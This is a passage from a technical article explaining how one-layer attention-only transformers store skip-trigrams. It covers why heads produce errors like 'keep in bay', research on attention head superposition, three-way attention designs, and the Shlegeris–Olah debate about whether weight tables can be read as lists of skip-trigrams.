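### What fits into 64 dimensions

An OV table has a rank of at most 64 because each entry is the dot product of two vectors of 64 numbers, one for the source token and one for the output token. This causes associations to interfere with one another. Suppose the vector for "keep" points in the same direction as the vector for "mind" and raises the logit of "mind" by 5. Another source token, with a vector of the same length in a random direction, changes that logit by about 5/√64, or 0.6, up or down. With 128 dimensions, the change would be about 0.4. Training can arrange the vectors so that they interfere less than random ones would,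 and can give low attention scores to source tokens that would still interfere, but every new association makes this harder.

A head can hold more than 64 associations. If the right token only has to get the highest logit, two dimensions are enough in principle. When all 50,000 tokens are spaced evenly around a circle, each token's vector has its largest dot product with itself. But its dot product with either neighbour is smaller by only about 8 parts in a billion, so the vectors would have to be enormous before the softmax gave the right token a clear lead. The useful capacity depends on how large a lead the model needs and how large its weights can get.

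### What the memorisation theorems count

Mahdavi, Liao and Thrampoulidis (2023), in *Memorization Capacity of Multi-Head Attention in Transformers*, prove that a layer with H heads of dimension d_h can memorise at least

H (min(n, d_h) − 1) + 1

examples, where n is the number of tokens in each text. An example is one whole text with its correct output. In the proof, each added head handles a new batch of examples, and attention that is close to all-or-nothing keeps it from disturbing the batches of earlier heads. Dana, Pydi and Chevaleyre (2025), in *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers*, raise the guarantee to

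H d_h + d

where d is the embedding size, and drop the restriction on text length. For 12 heads of dimension 64 and embeddings of 768, the formulas give 757 and 1,536 examples. Doubling either the number of heads or their dimension adds 768 to the second figure. The queries and keys in Dana and colleagues' construction need only one dimension, so the growth with head dimension comes from the values.

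Both results are minimums. They prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them or that a layer can't hold more. Using about 2.4 million weights for 1,536 examples is very inefficient, and trained models do better. Dana and colleagues trained one-layer models on all 2,500 pairs from a vocabulary of 50 tokens, each with one correct next token. This is close to storing a list of A, B → C patterns without gaps. With embeddings of 10 numbers, accuracy grew linearly with the number of heads, as in the formula, but more steeply. It grew with the square of the head dimension, whereas the formula grows only linearly. For 20 heads of dimension 10, the theorem guarantees 210 associations, or an accuracy of about 10%.

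Real text breaks the assumptions in several ways. Mahdavi and colleagues require that any n of the query vectors be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. In a one-layer language model the query comes from the current token, so all texts that end in "in" have the same query, unless position embeddings make the queries differ. They consider this kind of assumption better suited to continuous data such as images, and find that it holds for queries that have already passed through an attention layer. They also assume that each text has fewer tokens than the embedding has numbers.

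Dana and colleagues avoid those conditions, but their count assumes a single correct next token for each text, whereas "mind" follows "keep … in" only some of the time. They prove a stricter limit for full probability distributions. In general, a transformer can't reproduce more than d different distributions exactly, however many heads it has, and has to approximate the rest.

The theorems also count texts rather than skip-trigrams, and one skip-trigram can apply to any number of texts. "Keep the deadline in" and "keep what your sister told you in" are two examples to memorise in the theorems, but a head covers both with one score and one OV entry. So neither the figure of 1,536 nor any of these other results tells us how many skip-trigrams a layer holds. The update rules do suggest which ones a crowded head will keep. The total push on an entry grows with how often its pattern occurs and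 how large the remaining error is, so when two associations need the same direction, the head usually keeps the more common one.

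## Why a head that learns "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" also promotes "keep in bay"

Even with ample room, a head can be unable to learn both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" without a mistake. Both phrases share the source token "keep", and the OV table holds only one set of effects for it. To promote both phrases, that set has to raise the logits of "mind" and "bay" whenever the head attends to "keep", so the head also promotes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues call such wrong combinations skip-trigram "bugs". They saw these bugs frequently in their one-layer models, but they think learning both phrases probably still helps the model overall.

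### One set of effects for each source word

Elhage and colleagues compare a head to a function of three tokens that splits into two factors:

f(a,b,c) = f1(a,b) × f2(a,c)

Here a is the source token, b the destination token and c the output token. The first factor corresponds to the attention weight and the second to the OV entry. Neither factor contains both b and c, so the head cannot record that "in" goes with "mind" and "at" goes with "bay".

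Suppose that "keep" gets a weight of 0.8 from "in" and 0.6 from "at", and that o(keep, mind) and o(keep, bay) are both 5.

| Current token | Attention weight on "keep" | Change in the logit of "mind" | Change in the logit of "bay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| in | 0.8 | +4 | +4 |
| at | 0.6 | +3 | +3 |

Any attention weights and OV entries that raise both correct phrases also raise both wrong ones, since attention weights are never negative. The change for "keep in mind" times the change for "keep at bay" always equals the change for "keep in bay" times the change for "keep at mind", because both products contain the same two weights and the same two OV entries. Here both products are 12. If the changes for the correct phrases stay the same, training can reduce the change for one wrong phrase only by increasing the change for the other. For example, with a weight of 0.1 from "at" and an OV entry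 of 30 for "bay", "keep at bay" still gets +3 and "keep at mind" falls to +0.5, but "keep in bay" rises to +24.

Elhage and colleagues also report a bug involving QCanvas, a class in the programming library Qt, and another involving "Lloyd" and "Catherine", probably from the name Catherine Lloyd Burns. Names are prone to such bugs because tokenizers split them. Suppose "Lloyd" without a space becomes "L" and "loyd", and "Catherine" becomes "C" and "atherine". After an earlier " Lloyd", a head that has learned to complete both names also promotes "Latherine" and "Cloyd". Elhage and colleagues picked their examples partly because they were interesting, but they say such cases are very common in the full tables.

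### How the direct path hides the mistake

People reading such a model's output would rarely notice "keep in bay". Suppose that the direct path gives "mind" a probability of 0.2% after "in", as before, and gives "bay" 0.001%. A rise of 4 multiplies the odds of each word by about 55, which brings "mind" to about 10% but "bay" to only about 0.05%, or one chance in 2,000. Raising "bay" adds about 0.0007 bits to the model's loss at each "in" that follows a "keep", while raising "mind" reduces the loss there by 0.43 bits.

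Training can also adjust the direct path to compensate. But the entry b(in, bay) applies to every "in", and in these invented figures only 1% of them have a "keep" before them. If "bay" is equally rare with and without "keep", loss is lowest when the adjustment reduces the usual probability of "bay" after "in" from 0.001% to about 0.0007%. When there is an earlier "keep", the probability then falls to about 0.03%, which removes about a third of the error.

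The direct path gives much less protection when the wrong word is already common. Take keep … on → time, as in "keep the trains running on time". Suppose "time" has a 2% probability after "on" in general and 10% when "keep" appears earlier, but 1% after "in" with or without "keep". With attention weights on "keep" of 0.8 from "in" and 0.6 from "on", an OV entry of 2.8 would give the right probability after "keep … on", but it would also raise the probability of "time" after "keep … in" from 1% to nearly 9%.

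If the two contexts are equally common and the rest of the model stays fixed, the loss is lowest with an OV entry of about 1.8. "Time" then has a probability of 5.8% after "keep … on", where it should be 10%, and 4.2% after "keep … in", where it should be 1%. The head lowers the total loss over one context of each kind by 0.076 bits, while a head that could treat the two contexts separately would lower it by 0.122 bits.

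Bugs like "keep in bay" are therefore only part of the problem. Heads also learn some correct associations too weakly, or not at all, because those associations would worsen predictions after another destination token. Researchers can't find these missing associations by looking for large entries in the tables, as they can with the bugs.

Elhage and colleagues did not measure either part. They asked how much loss the bugs cause and whether larger models have them too, perhaps partly masked by other effects. Nobody appears to have published an answer to the first question since. Measuring the loss would require comparing the model with one that lacks the restriction but is otherwise the same. Such a model is hard to build because most ways of lifting the restriction also give the model other abilities.

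### Sharing the phrases among several heads

A model with several heads can avoid the mistake by giving each phrase a head of its own. One head attends to "keep" only from "in" and raises "mind", while another attends to it only from "at" and raises "bay". This uses up heads quickly, since "keep" also occurs in "keep on track", "keep out of reach" and many other phrases. With H heads, the total effect of "keep" on the logit of C is

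Σ_h a^h(B, keep) o^h(keep, C)

For a fixed source token, each head contributes a table of effects whose rows are all multiples of one another. The sum of H such tables has rank at most H, so 12 heads can give "keep" at most 12 independent sets of effects.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), Jermyn, Olah and Henighan studied what happens when a model has more phrases to learn than heads. They call skip-trigrams OV-incoherent if several destination tokens attend to the same source token and the right output depends on which of them is attending, as with keep … in → mind and keep … at → bay. They trained small one-layer transformers on sequences of random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams occurred more often than chance. When these skip-trigrams outnumbered the heads, the models spread each one over at least two heads.

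In an invented example, two heads handle "keep in mind", "keep at bay" and "keep on track". The first head attends to "keep" from "in" and "on", and the second attends to it from "at" and "on". When they attend to "keep", the first adds 2 to "mind", −1 to "bay" and 1.5 to "track", and the second adds −1 to "mind", 2 to "bay" and 1.5 to "track".

| Current token | Heads that attend to "keep" | "mind" | "bay" | "track" |
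|---|---|---|---|---|
| in | First | 2 | −1 | 1.5 |
| at | Second | −1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| on | Both | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The right word gets the highest logit in every row, although neither head alone ever ranks "track" first. Someone who looked only at the first head would conclude that it handles "keep in mind" but gets "track" wrong. Based on their own models, Anthropic's researchers also advised caution in studying one head at a time.

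They interpreted the result as superposition. Earlier toy models had stored more features than they had neurons by giving the features overlapping directions, which works as long as few features are active at once. The May note proposed that skip-trigrams can share attention heads in a similar way.

### Two heads that cancel each other

Two months later, the same group gave a different explanation. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023*, Conerly, Jermyn and Olah worked out how a simpler model with two heads solves the task, and found that two heads are enough for a large number of OV-incoherent skip-trigrams, with no loss.

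In the "keep" example, head 0 always attends to the current token. It raises "mind" when that token is "in" and "bay" when it is "at", whether or not "keep" appears earlier in the text. If "keep" does appear, head 1 attends to it, and its OV entries for "keep" are zero, so it changes nothing. Otherwise, head 1 attends to the current token and subtracts exactly what head 0 added.

| Text | Head 0 | Head 1 | Total |
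|---|---|---|---|
| keep … in | "mind" +4 | Attends to "keep", adds 0 | "mind" +4 |
| in, without "keep" | "mind" +4 | Attends to "in", "mind" −4 | 0 |
| keep … at | "bay" +3 | Attends to "keep", adds 0 | "bay" +3 |
| at, without "keep" | "bay" +3 | Attends to "at", "bay" −3 | 0 |

The logit of "bay" never changes after "in", so the bug is gone. If head 1 divides its attention between "keep" and the current token, the combined effect of the two heads is head 0's effect multiplied by the weight on "keep". For example, with a weight of 0.8 on "keep", head 1 subtracts a fifth of what head 0 adds, and the logit of "mind" rises by 3.2.

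The two heads also have to cancel precisely when "keep" is absent. If head 1 gives 10% of its attention to other, harmless words, it removes only 3.6 of the 4 that head 0 adds. That leaves "mind" raised by 0.4 after every ordinary "in", which increases its odds by about half. The current token therefore has to outscore all the other words together, much like the sink in an ordinary skip-trigram head, and "keep" has to outscore the current token.

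In a language model, the direct path could replace head 0, because it also adds a fixed amount to each logit depending on the current token. The direct path would then make the logit for "mind" too high after "in", and one head would lower it whenever "keep" was missing. A researcher who read that head's OV table would find that "in" lowers "mind" and that "keep" has no effect on it, and might well miss the skip-trigram.

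In the trained models, according to Conerly and colleagues, the two heads divide the skip-trigrams between them, rather than one head writing and the other cancelling as in this account. The models were trained on artificial sequences, and Anthropic asks readers to treat these updates like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting. The algorithm shows what one layer can do with this task, but it is not evidence that language models handle "keep" in this way.

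### What the cancelling heads cannot separate

The two heads together still compute a product of two factors, but the factors are different:

f(a,b,c) = f1(a,b) × g(b,c)

The source token now determines only whether the effect appears, and the destination token determines which words it raises. This fixes the problem for phrases that share a source token, but it now occurs for phrases that share a destination token. To add believe … in → God, head 0 has to raise "God" as well as "mind" after "in", and head 1 has to attend to "believe" as well as "keep". The two heads then also promote "keep in God" and "believe in mind". An ordinary head can learn this pair without the error because "keep" and "believe" have separate entries in its OV table.

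A model can combine both methods. Suppose an ordinary head raises "mind" and "bay" by 2 each when it attends to "keep", and "God" by 2 when it attends to "believe". If "keep" or "believe" came earlier, the cancelling pair raises "mind" and "God" by 2 each after "in", and "bay" by 2 after "at".

| Text | Ordinary head | Cancelling pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep … in | "mind" +2, "bay" +2 | "mind" +2, "God" +2 | "mind" +4, "bay" +2, "God" +2 |
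| keep … at | "mind" +2, "bay" +2 | "bay" +2 | "bay" +4, "mind" +2 |
| believe … in | "God" +2 | "mind" +2, "God" +2 | "God" +4, "mind" +2 |

The right word leads by 2 in every row because it is the only one that fits both the source token and the destination token. The wrong words still rise, but the direct path can hide much of that. This sum would fail if the pairings reversed for another source word, as in the logical function XOR. Pairings seldom reverse in ordinary phrases, so three heads may remove much of the bug, although they only add up pairs and never represent the three-word pattern itself.

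### Whether the heads are in superposition

The two-head algorithm made Conerly and colleagues less certain that "attention head superposition" was the best description of the toy models, in the strict sense of features as directions in activation space. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* explains the difference between the two terms. A neuron or head is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Superposition is one possible explanation, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are nearly at right angles. Heads that write and cancel are polysemantic because they take part in many skip-trigrams, but this doesn't require more features than dimensions. The task had seemed to require more heads than the model had because the researchers were counting skip-trigrams, while the model had learned a more compact algorithm.

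Greenspan and Wynroe, whose work Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) cites as related, studied the opposite problem in a toy model. The current token is always the same, and the right output depends on two earlier tokens. They call this case OV-coherent. Each text ends in the token 0 and contains, among irrelevant tokens, two signal tokens from 1 to 4, which may be the same. Each of the ten possible pairs, ignoring order, has its own output. A one-layer model with two heads learned the task perfectly.

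The heads in this model gave nearly all their attention to one signal token at a time, and they ranked the tokens in opposite orders. The first head's order was 1, 4, 3, 2, and the second's was 2, 3, 4, 1. The token a head attends to therefore also implies that any token ranked above it is absent. If the text contains 3 and 4, the first head attends to 4, which implies that there is no 1, so it raises the outputs for 4 with 2, 4 with 3 and 4 with 4. The second head attends to 3, which implies that there is no 2, so it raises the outputs for 3 with 1, 3 with 3 and 3 with 4. The output for 3 and 4 is the only one that both heads raise.

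Greenspan and Wynroe also presented this as superposition, but a critic objected that the task does not need it. One head with at least four dimensions can attend equally to all the signal tokens and let each raise the four outputs whose pairs contain it. The correct output then gets two contributions and the others get one, apart from a small adjustment for repeated tokens. On this view, having more skip-trigrams than heads is little evidence of superposition, because skip-trigrams are the wrong units to count. One of the two researchers largely accepted the criticism. He added that two heads with one dimension each could also solve the task, even though they cannot use the simple solution, and that trained models with larger heads still tended to use the opposite rankings.

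Anthropic's 2024 update gives a clearer case of superposition, under more artificial conditions. Jermyn, Olah and Conerly generated five "true" heads with random OV weights and random attention patterns, most of whose entries were zero. They trained a model to reproduce the five heads' combined effect with only two heads, each a weighted mixture of the originals. The geometry of the learned mixtures closely resembled that in earlier toy models of neurons, where features often form regular polyhedra. The effect tended to disappear when the OV weights were dense. The model received the five attention patterns as input and only had to mix them, whereas a real head computes its pattern from queries and keys.

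Evidence from trained networks is suggestive. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), a small network with eight 8-dimensional heads had to learn skip-trigrams for 12,800 classes. When the researchers sharpened the attention of a single head, that head often did better alone, but the network often did worse when the other heads were active too. One would expect this if the heads had learned to offset one another's errors, though the paper calls the evidence preliminary. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), which grew out of a search for attention head superposition in large language models, points to groups of heads that seem to do the same thing on certain texts. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) argues from similar observations that a unit of attention can be spread over several heads,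 each containing parts of several units.

Some researchers have tried to undo the sharing, so that each skip-trigram belongs to one head again. They trained a replacement for the attention layer, called a gated attention block, to reproduce the original layer's outputs. The block has twice as many heads, and each head has a gate that can reduce or shut off its attention between a particular pair of tokens. A penalty discourages several heads from opening their gates for the same pair.

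One of their test models had four heads and five OV-incoherent skip-trigrams. Single heads handled four of the skip-trigrams, and the fifth needed all four heads. In the eight-head replacement, each of the five needed only one head, which still gave the right answer when the researchers switched off the others. They did not work out how the original heads handled the fifth together, and they tested the method only on toy models. The method would not help with computations that draw on several source tokens, as in the model of Greenspan and Wynroe. It also leaves the bug in place, because the replacement copies the original layer's outputs, including the mistakes.

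An Anthropic team has tried a similar idea on larger models. The team trained a wide layer with many heads to imitate one attention layer of the model under study, and described the work on Anthropic's research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread. The team calls this approach ambitious and followed it with narrower studies of single questions.

### Letting two words act together

The bug would disappear if some part of the model could respond to the combination of "keep" and "in", which a feed-forward layer can do. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) shows how this works in a bilinear layer, a simplified feed-forward layer that multiplies two linear functions of its input. If the input is the sum of parts from "keep" and "in", the output includes products of the two parts. The product for "keep" and "in" can make "mind" more likely, while the product for "keep" and "at" makes "bay" more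 likely.

The paper lists such products for a trained model. For skip-trigrams that end in a quotation mark, 99 of the 100 largest weights for one head combine a verb such as "say", "shout" or "whisper" with a comma or colon. This shows that a feed-forward layer learns combinations of source and destination tokens, but not how far it corrects the heads' errors.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2025), in *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions*, propose to change attention itself. In their HyperAttention, the current token attends to pairs of tokens instead of single ones. The score of the pair at positions j and k is

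score(i; j,k) = Σ_r q_i[r] × k_j[r] × k′_k[r]

where q_i is the query of the current token, k_j and k′_k are the keys of the two other tokens, and r runs over the entries of these vectors. The softmax runs over all pairs. Each pair also has its own value, which the layer computes by multiplying the values of its two tokens entry by entry.

They illustrate the remedy with "keep the deadline in". An ordinary head attends to "keep" and raises both "mind" and "bay". A HyperAttention head can attend to the pair "keep" and "deadline", whose value raises "mind" but not "bay". This example avoids the bug by using a third word, so a pattern tied to "deadline" doesn't help with "keep the budget in" unless the model represents the two nouns similarly. The remedy therefore loses some of the generality that makes skip-trigrams useful.

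But their definition also lets a pair include the current token, which offers a more direct solution. The pair "keep" and "in" can have a value that makes "mind" more likely, and the pair "keep" and "at" a value that makes "bay" more likely, regardless of the words between them. The effect on the output then depends on the source and destination together, which the factored form does not allow.

The main drawback is the amount of computation, which grows with L³ for a text of L tokens, compared with L² for ordinary attention. At the end of a 2,000-token text, the last token has about 2 million pairs to compare. Dilution also gets worse. In an ordinary head, "keep" needs a score of 7.78 to get a weight of 0.8 against 600 other tokens, but a pair that competes with every other pair in the same text needs about 13.5.

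Ustaomeroglu and Qu describe a way to reduce the cost. Without the softmax, the output is a sum over j and k of products, and changing the order of the additions lets the model sum over j and over k separately:

Σ_r Σ_s q_i[r] × (Σ_j k_j[r] v_j[s]) × (Σ_k k′_k[r] v′_k[s])

The model then multiplies the result for each s by an output weight. The work grows only in proportion to L times the square of the head dimension. With the softmax, an approximation can achieve something similar, but the guarantee requires the entries of the queries and keys to stay very small, growing more slowly than the cube root of log L. Small entries make it harder for the head to single out one pair in a long text.

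They tested HyperAttention on language by training models with one layer, one head and a window of 256 tokens on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

| Type of attention | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 62.28 |
| HyperFeatureAttention | 60.22 |
| HyperAttention | 51.26 |
| HyperAttention with separate keys and values for the two tokens | 48.50 |

The first version of HyperAttention lowers the loss by about 0.28 bits per token compared with ordinary attention, and the version with separate keys and values lowers it by about 0.36. These are large differences for a single layer. HyperFeatureAttention, the other proposal, multiplies several attention patterns together but still gives each source token a value that does not depend on the destination token. It therefore keeps the factored form, and lowers the loss by only about 0.05 bits.

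The comparison is still poor evidence about the bug. Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not measure how often the models promoted combinations like "keep in bay". A layer that attends to pairs can also learn many patterns unrelated to the bug, such as those involving two earlier words. The models had feed-forward layers too, so even the ordinary one had some way to correct the error. They also used very different amounts of computation. If each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, a full window of 256 tokens has 86 times as many scores for pairs as for single tokens. A fairer test would give the ordinary model more heads or layers until it used as much computation. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's larger test, with three layers and 1,024 tokens, compared only ordinary attention and HyperFeatureAttention.

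Other three-way designs have appeared since. *Beyond Pairwise Attention* (2026) runs ordinary attention and attention to pairs side by side and merges the results, so that simple patterns need not go through pairs. *Boltzmann Attention* (2026) adds a learned strength for every group of three positions in the text. On Shakespeare's works, this three-way version did slightly worse than the two-way version, by 0.061 in perplexity with four positions and by less with more positions, though it did help with matching nested brackets. Because the learned strengths are the same whatever words fill the positions, we can't tell from this result whether a three-way term for "keep", "in" and "mind" would improve a language model.

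## Competition for attention: what one layer computes beyond a list of skip-trigrams

Attention weights sum to 1, so one strongly matching token can take most of the weight away from "keep" even in a short text, just as thousands of weak matches do in a long one. A list of skip-trigrams cannot represent this, because each entry changes the logits by the same amount regardless of the other words in the text.

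### A word that switches off "keep … in → mind"

In the seven-token example without a start marker, "keep" gets a score of 3.18 from "in", the other six tokens get 0, and the head raises the logit of "mind" by 4. But in a Python program, "keep" might be the name of a list and "in" part of a loop, as in "keep = [n for n in". The next token is then the name of another variable, and hardly ever "mind". Suppose one of the other six tokens is "def", the keyword that begins a function in Python, and that it gets a score of 7 from "in" and changes no logit.

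The exponential of 7 is about 1,097, so the exponentials now add up to 24 + 1,097 + 5 = 1,126. The weight on "keep" falls from 0.8 to 0.02, and the logit of "mind" rises by only 0.1.

| Earlier words | Change in the logit of "mind" from the head | Change from a list with the same single effects |
|---|---|---|
| Neither "keep" nor "def" | 0 | 0 |
| "keep" only | +4 | +4 |
| "def" only | 0 | 0 |
| Both | +0.1 | +4 |

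In a list, the effect of two words together is always the sum of their separate effects, so the last row must be 4 + 0. A list could instead contain an entry that lowers "mind" by 4 after "def … in". That would lower "mind" even in programs without "keep", which does little harm because "mind" is so rare there. But the head may also contain believe … in → God and Israel … K → nes, and the list would need another negative entry for each. In the head, "def" can suppress all these skip-trigrams at once if its attention score is high from every destination token.

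Someone reading the head's tables would probably overlook "def", because it has no effect on any logit and the formula that ranks source tokens would give it a zero. "Keep" works the same way in the cancelling heads for "keep in mind" and "keep at bay".

Some heads in large models switch off in certain kinds of text. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) describes a head in Meta's Llama 2 7B that is active on text from GitHub, a website for sharing code, and dormant on text from Wikipedia. A dormant head of this kind uses the start marker as a sink.

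They reproduced this in a one-layer model with one head and a feed-forward layer. After any of three trigger characters, the model had to repeat the character before the trigger. After any other character, it had to follow fixed bigram frequencies. The trained head attended to the preceding character at triggers and to the start marker elsewhere, and removing the head did not change the bigram predictions. This shows that a head can learn when to do nothing. It is weaker evidence for words like "def", because a head also attends to the start marker when nothing in the text matches.

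### Four strings that no list can predict

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris used competition for attention to show that a one-layer attention-only transformer can do something that no list of skip-trigrams can. His example is a language with only four texts:

ACQT, ADQF, BCQF, BDQT

The model has to predict the last letter, which comes after Q. That letter is T if either the first letter is A or the second letter is D, but not both, and F otherwise. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the two conditions. Knowing only one of the first two letters leaves T and F equally likely, but knowing both determines the answer.

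To see why a list fails, write m(X,Y) for the logit of T minus the logit of F after Q, when the text begins with X and Y. In a list, this lead is a sum:

m(X,Y) = c + u(X) + v(Y)

Here c comes from Q itself, u(X) from the skip-trigrams that begin with the first letter, and v(Y) from those that begin with the second. Therefore

m(A,C) + m(B,D) = m(A,D) + m(B,C)

because both sides equal 2c + u(A) + u(B) + v(C) + v(D). Correct predictions would need a positive left side, since T follows AC and BD, and a negative right side, since F follows AD and BC. At least one of the four predictions must be wrong. Letting the entries depend on position does not help, because each letter always occupies the same place.

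A list can get three of the strings right, but its average loss never falls below one bit, the loss from giving both letters equal probability. The equation implies that the right letter's lead over the wrong one averages zero across the four strings. Under cross-entropy, a lead for the wrong letter raises the loss by more than an equal lead for the right letter lowers it.

Shlegeris gives a geometric proof. A list of skip-trigrams amounts to a logistic regression on two yes-or-no facts, and no straight line separates two opposite corners of a square from the other two. Four-token patterns, such as A … C … Q → T, would solve this task, but he argues that for patterns of any fixed length, a one-layer model with enough heads and a large enough vocabulary can compute functions that a list of such patterns cannot.

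### Two heads that predict all four

Shlegeris solves the task with two heads and attention scores of magnitude 100,000 or more, but much smaller scores are enough. The table gives the attention score each token gets from Q and the token's effect on the logits when its attention weight is 1.

| Token | Score in head 1 | Effect in head 1 | Score in head 2 | Effect in head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
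| A | −5 | None | 5 | None |
| B | 5 | None | −5 | None |
| C | 0 | T +5 | 0 | F +5 |
| D | 0 | F +5 | 0 | T +5 |
| Q | −5 | None | −5 | None |

In "ACQ", the exponentials in head 1 are 0.007 for A, 1 for C and 0.007 for Q. C's weight is therefore 1/1.014, or 0.987, and T rises by 4.93. In head 2, the exponential for A is 148, so C's weight is only 0.007 and F rises by 0.03. The other strings work the same way.

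| Text | Head 1 adds | Head 2 adds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACQ | T +4.93 | F +0.03 | T leads by 4.90 |
| ADQ | F +4.93 | T +0.03 | F leads by 4.90 |
| BCQ | T +0.03 | F +4.93 | F leads by 4.90 |
| BDQ | F +0.03 | T +4.93 | T leads by 4.90 |

If T and F are the only candidates, the right letter gets a probability of 99.3% in every case, and the loss is about 0.01 bits.

A list of the skip-trigrams in these heads would contain C … Q → T and D … Q → F for head 1, and C … Q → F and D … Q → T for head 2. The two pairs cancel each other. A and B would not appear in the list because they don't directly affect any logit, although they determine which head acts. Freezing the attention weights also hides their role. If the weights come from a run on "ACQ" and B then replaces A, the model still predicts T, while an ordinary run on "BCQ" predicts F.

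One head could not solve this task, whatever its scores. The lead of T over F would then be a constant from the direct path, b, plus a weighted average of each token's effect, where d_j is how much the token at position j favours T over F. Multiplying the lead by the sum of the exponentials, which is positive, leaves its sign unchanged and gives

Σ_j exp(s_j) × (d_j + b)

This expression has one term for each token, so the proof for lists applies to its sign. The size of a single head's effects can still differ from what a list would give, as in the examples with "keep" and "def". With several heads, even the order of the candidates can depend on combinations of earlier tokens.

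Shlegeris expects gradient descent to learn this solution fairly easily, though he reports no experiment. Training would start slowly. If all table entries are zero, T and F are equally likely given any one letter, so the average gradient for every OV entry is zero. The small random values in the initial weights would have to break the tie.

### A trained model with two heads

Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained one-layer models on a different task, predicting the indirect object of a sentence. For example, the next word after "When John and Mary met, John gave a book to" should be "Mary". Earlier research had found that GPT-2 small does this task with several kinds of heads that work in sequence.

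Adhikari reduced the sentence to a start marker, two different names, one of those names again, and a separator. The model then had to predict the name that occurred only once. After "John Mary John" the answer is "Mary", and after "John Mary Mary" it is "John". With six names there are 60 possible sequences, and every training batch contained all of them. Each embedding had eight numbers, and the model had either one head of dimension 8 or two heads of dimension 4. Both versions have the same number of weights.

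With one head, the model attended about equally to the two names in the text and copied both, giving each a probability of about 50%. With two heads, it predicted all 60 answers correctly. It had trained on all 60, so this shows that two heads can represent the task, but not that they would handle new names.

One of the two heads attends about equally to the first two names and raises the logits of both. The other gives, on average, half its attention to the third name, which repeats one of them, and nearly a quarter to each of the first two. Its output mainly favours the right name over the wrong one. The two heads' contributions largely cancel for the wrong name and reinforce each other for the right one. Adhikari calls the first head additive and the second contrastive, and notes that the distinction is not exact.

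Averaged over the texts in which the second name is repeated, the contrastive head attends to the repetition and to the first name. Averaged over those in which the first name is repeated, it attends to the repetition and to the second name. Both averages show attention to the name that occurs only once, but a one-layer head cannot pick out that name directly. The score of "John" in first place does not depend on which name is in third place, so for a given pair of names, the ratio between the weights on the first two places is the same whichever name is repeated.

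The averages fit a head that scores some names higher than others and the third place higher than the first two. In each text, such a head attends mostly to the higher-scoring name, and to its second occurrence if the name is repeated. If "Mary" outscores "John", the head attends to the second place in "John Mary John" and the third place in "John Mary Mary". The place it attends to therefore shows whether the higher-scoring name is the repeated one. If the values also carry position, the head can favour high-scoring names in "John Mary John" and low-scoring names in "John Mary Mary". This resembles the heads of Greenspan and Wynroe, which ranked the signal tokens so that attention to one token implied the absence of others.

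Adhikari argues that the result supports Shlegeris because skip-trigrams cannot solve the task. That is true of skip-trigrams that ignore position, at least if they treat all names alike. If each name raises its own logit, the repeated name gets twice the boost and ends up with the highest logit. If each name lowers its own logit, the names that do not appear in the text end up with the highest logits.

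But Shlegeris's proof also covers skip-trigrams that depend on position, and a list of these can solve Adhikari's task, because every prompt has its names in the same places. Suppose a name in either of the first two places raises its own logit by 10, and a name in third place lowers its own logit by 5. After "John Mary John", "Mary" is at +10, "John" at +5 and every absent name at 0. So the perfect score is not evidence that one layer can do more than a list, even if the trained heads relied on competition to reach it.

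A model that Adhikari trained without position embeddings is more relevant. It reached about 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing between the two names in the text. A list of skip-trigrams without positions cannot solve this version, but it might also do better than guessing, so the result would be more convincing if it were compared with the accuracy of the best such list. Adhikari also notes that the sequences all have the same six-token form, and that longer or more varied ones might need a more complicated mechanism.

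### What the counterexample means for reading the tables

Shlegeris and some other readers had understood Elhage and colleagues to claim that one can rewrite a one-layer attention-only model as a set of bigrams and skip-trigrams and read these from its weights. Shlegeris accepts this for the bigrams in the direct path, but he rejects the conclusion that every parameter in the attention heads has an understandable meaning.

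In his view, we understand a parameter if we can tell what role it plays without knowing the other parameters or the texts the model processes. The score of 5 for B in head 1 does not meet this standard, because its role is to draw attention away from C and D, and we can see that only by comparing it with their scores. Even a model that behaves exactly like a list poses a problem, because the tables alone do not show which entries would compete in real texts.

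Shlegeris's example from language is a head that suggests related nouns in news articles but is turned off in Python files because it attends to keywords there. He says nobody should rule this out without evidence, but he does not claim that models work this way. He is sceptical of any attempt to understand models without considering the texts they receive.

Chris Olah, a co-author of the paper, welcomed the example. He had known that skip-trigrams compete for attention but had not realised that competition could produce this behaviour. He uses "skip-trigram" as a way of talking about a pair of entries in the QK and OV tables, and he sees the example as showing what happens when several pairs apply at once. He compares the scores to how strongly proteins tend to bind to one another. A protein that binds more strongly can block another, but each still has its own binding strength. He also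 says that the paper's phrase "independent skip-trigram models" referred to separate heads, not to separate skip-trigrams within a head.

Olah agrees that looking at real texts helps. Calling "keep in bay" a bug already requires knowledge of English that the weights do not provide. But he wants to know whether models will be safe in situations unlike their training data, and an explanation that depends on particular texts may fail in those situations. In Anthropic's early days, he studied how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions. He quickly found patterns, but the explanation failed on ordinary training text, where the same components also did other things, which were often their main role.

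The scores of 7 and 3.18 also give the result for an unusual program with twenty occurrences of "keep", one "def" and five other tokens. The twenty occurrences together get a weight of about 0.3, and the logit of "mind" rises by 1.5. A researcher who studied only typical programs might conclude that "def" blocks "keep", a rule that fails in this case. But we can't tell from the scores that "def" and "keep" often occur in the same program, or which of the billions of other possible competitions for attention ever take place.

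The two therefore agree on the mathematics. Together with the softmax, the tables determine every prediction the model makes, so Olah can fairly say that they describe its algorithm. Shlegeris is right that reading the entries one at a time can give the wrong answer, and for his four strings it gives no answer. Olah also suggested combining the two approaches by starting from the full tables and then using texts that actually occur to work out which entries block which.

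### What else one-layer models may do

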